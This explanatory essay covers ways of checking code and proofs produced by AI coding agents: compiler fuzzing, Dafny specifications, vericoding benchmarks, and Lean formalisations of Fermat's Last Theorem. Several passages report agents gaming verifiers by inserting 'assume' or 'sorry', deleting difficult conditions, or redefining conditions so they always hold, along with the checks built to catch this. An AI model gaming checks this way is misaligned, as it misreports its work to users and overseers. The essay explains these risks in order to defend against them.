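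John Regehr, a computer scientist whose research group made Csmith and YARPGen, saw a report that the new compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from the first tool and 5 of 101 from the second. Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen and cut each failing program down to a few lines. One of them divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The answer, ignoring the remainder, is 1,119,164,001, but the compiled program printed something else. Such mistakes with large numbers were common. In one place, the compiler assumed that a number fitted a format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647 when it might not.

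Regehr gave the short programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GCC and another established compiler for reference and no other guidance. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more mistranslations. If the repaired compiler still got one such program in 50,000 wrong, the chance of 200,000 clean tests would be only about 2%:

(1 − 1/50,000)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

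Regehr got this result without trying to understand the compiler's code. It is strong evidence about the parts of C that the two tools generate, but it doesn't cover the rest of the language, where Regehr expects more bugs. A reference compiler is also only a partial oracle, because the 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and a program with any of them has no correct output. When Codex was given one such program by mistake, it made a bad repair, which Regehr noticed and threw away.

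Regehr also kept generating new programs, which matters because a retest on the same programs can't show whether a compiler has improved on others. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler written by agents, which mistranslated six of 100 Csmith programs. Repairs fixed all six, but the retest used the same 100 programs.

People who want a faster version of an old program, or the same program in another language, can use the old one as a reference in the same way. People who want an entirely new program need a different kind of oracle.

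### A specification for sorting

A formal specification can fill that gap. Suppose a function receives a list *a* and returns a sorted list *b*. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can express what the function must do in two conditions:

- `forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]` means that no item in *b* is larger than an item that comes after it.
- `multiset(b) == multiset(a)` means that every value appears in *b* exactly as often as in *a*.

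The specification doesn't prescribe a method. The code might find the smallest item, swap it into first place, and repeat with the remaining items until none are left. A proof that this code meets the two conditions relies mainly on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every round. Here the invariant could be that after *i* rounds, the first *i* items are in order and none of them is larger than any remaining item.

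Before the first round, *i* is 0 and the statement is trivially true. Each round moves the smallest remaining item into the next position, so the statement is still true when *i* increases by one. When *i* reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order. The second condition holds because swapping two items never adds or removes a value. Dafny checks these steps for every possible list, while a test covers only one.

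The verifier is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, so its result doesn't depend on which agent wrote the proof, how many attempts it took or what the log contains. If the invariant is false, or too weak to establish the conditions, Dafny rejects the file. An auditor can run the verifier again without reading any of the agents' messages.

Machine-checked proofs are a useful check only if the agents can't skip steps or change what they have to prove. An agent could skip a step with `assume` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, or it could delete a difficult condition. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the code and proof. A script then confirms that the original conditions are still there and rejects known shortcuts, and Dafny checks the proof. Finally, a reviewer agent looks for subtler tricks,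 such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

Some parts of a verified program remain outside the proof. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote together with Lean proofs that its translation is correct. The proofs don't cover the part that reads the program text or the part that prints the finished instructions, and they rely on a description of the processor that might be wrong. To check that description, Rinard's system generated short random instruction sequences, ran each on both the description and the real processor, and compared the results. It found defects, which a repair agent fixed.

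### When a proof proves too little

If the second sorting condition is missing, a function that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention in *AlgoVeri* that they checked their own specifications for this kind of gap.

A more careful author might also require *b* to have the same length as *a* and contain the same set of values. This would still let a function turn [3, 1, 2, 2] into [1, 2, 3, 3], which is sorted, has four items and contains only the values 1, 2 and 3. Dafny could correctly verify code that does this, and a traceability link from the requirement "sort the list" to the verified function would also be valid.

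Such gaps occur in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a sample of programs that models had verified and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of the specifications in another benchmark contained errors, even though its creators had tested them.

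A specification can also omit requirements that everyone takes for granted. Breen and colleagues translated verified solutions to programming-contest problems into Python and ran them under the contest's time and memory limits. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 all failed because they took too long or used too much memory, which the specifications didn't restrict. Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python rather than the original code.

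### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked them for code and proofs. Zhao and colleagues did the same for 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in three languages. Verus is a verifier for Rust programs.

| Tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one model | 82% | 44% | 27% |
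| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues, best result | 43% | 25% | 14% |

Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean needs more of them spelled out. Zhao and colleagues' tasks are harder because they involve facts about a whole data structure, such as whether a tree stays balanced after an insertion. Their percentages also exclude programs that passed the verifier by cheating or by using a simpler algorithm than the task required. Excluding these programs lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 56% to 40%.

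Feedback from the verifier helps a lot. On 250 contest problems, Breen and colleagues' system verified 56.4% of its solutions with up to 20 attempts each, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. All three studies used older models than the best ones of late 2026, which would probably do better.

In these tests, the models received the specification with the task. A pipeline that starts from a user's request has to write one itself.

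### Seven agents that write their own specifications

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) presents VCG, a pipeline of seven agents that does this. A planner divides the problem into components, and other agents write a Dafny specification, the code and the proof for each. Conventional software then translates the verified components into Python or Rust. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

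The researchers had VCG attempt each of 687 programming problems ten times, then checked both the programs and the specifications. To test a specification, they turned its conditions into a small program and ran that program on right and wrong answers. For the input [3, 1, 2], a good sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [1, 2].

| Stage reached | Programs | Share of attempts |
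|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 6,870 | 100% |
| Dafny verified every component | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| The program also passed hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| The specification also passed its checks | 535 | 7.8% |

About 15% of the fully verified programs failed the hidden tests. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that a faulty translation or a faulty test could also cause these failures.

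The last row is more worrying for an auditor, because only 41% of the programs that were verified and passed the tests had a specification that passed all its checks. The others may well work, but their proofs don't establish that they do what the user wanted. A proof is still better than an agent's approval, because anyone can read the specification and see exactly what the proof covers, but someone would have to read VCG's specifications before relying on its proofs.

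The word "verified" can mean even less than this. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier pipeline that uses Dafny, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval's short tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their results at all. For those, Dafny had confirmed properties such as that the code would eventually stop, but not that its answers were right, so the 99.1% doesn't measure correctness. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a separate specification, though a condition can be meaningful without doing so. The earlier pipeline was never presented as proving more, since it left the expected answers to ordinary tests that ran later.

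### Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematicians often have an exact statement of what they need to show, which programmers lack. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in Lean in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

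The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents generated about six billion tokens to produce it. At ordinary reading speed, a person would need more than 30 years without a break to read that much text. Nobody has to, because confidence in the result depends on a few short checks:

- Lean accepts the whole proof.
- The proof contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms.
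- The statement at the end is really Fermat's Last Theorem. A program compared it with the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and the two matched.

In several early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from those attempts. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of the dependencies between theorems. None of this affects whether the proof is correct. A faulty definition of an intermediate concept might have left the agents stuck, but they couldn't have used it to prove a false final theorem, whereas a faulty design in a software pipeline can carry through to the finished program.

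The same checks also work with a different team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers proved the theorem in 28.7 hours, without the platform or a researcher's directions. They had some help from the first run, including 47 proved lemmas and a list of 59 milestones. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first run's. Readers can check whether it is correct without knowing how the thousand agents divided the work.

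A computer-checked proof doesn't have to teach anyone any mathematics, though. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though we learn a lot about what formalisation can now do.

For less famous theorems, the formal statement also needs checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is the weak-specification problem again, but it is easier to handle in mathematics, where the original problem is usually precise and many experts know what it means.

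### Why most software has no exact statement

Users who ask for an app usually haven't decided everything it should do. If the app lets people send messages, the user may not think about what should happen to those messages when the sender deletes their account until someone does it, and then may change their mind. Deleting the messages leaves gaps in other people's conversations, and keeping them may upset the person who left. Other wishes, such as that a game should be fun or a menu easy to understand, have no obvious formal version.

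Writing down every decision can also take as much work as programming. A specification for sorting needs only two conditions because the result has a simple relationship to the input. An online shop must handle refunds, expired discounts, failed payments and two customers buying the last item at once, and each needs its own rules. A specification covering all of them may be nearly as long as the code and nearly as easy to get wrong.

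Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking specifications is the main bottleneck, because only the user can ultimately judge whether one is correct. Most users can't read Dafny, but they can answer questions about examples. One of the ways Lahiri gives to make a request more exact is to use simple tests that distinguish between its likely interpretations.

A Gomoku program's `check_winner` function is easy to specify formally, and agents could prove it correct. They could do this whether the specified rule requires exactly five stones in a row or accepts five or more, so the proof wouldn't help anyone choose between the two rules. The pipeline could find out which rule the user wants by showing them a board with six black stones in a row and asking whether Black has won.
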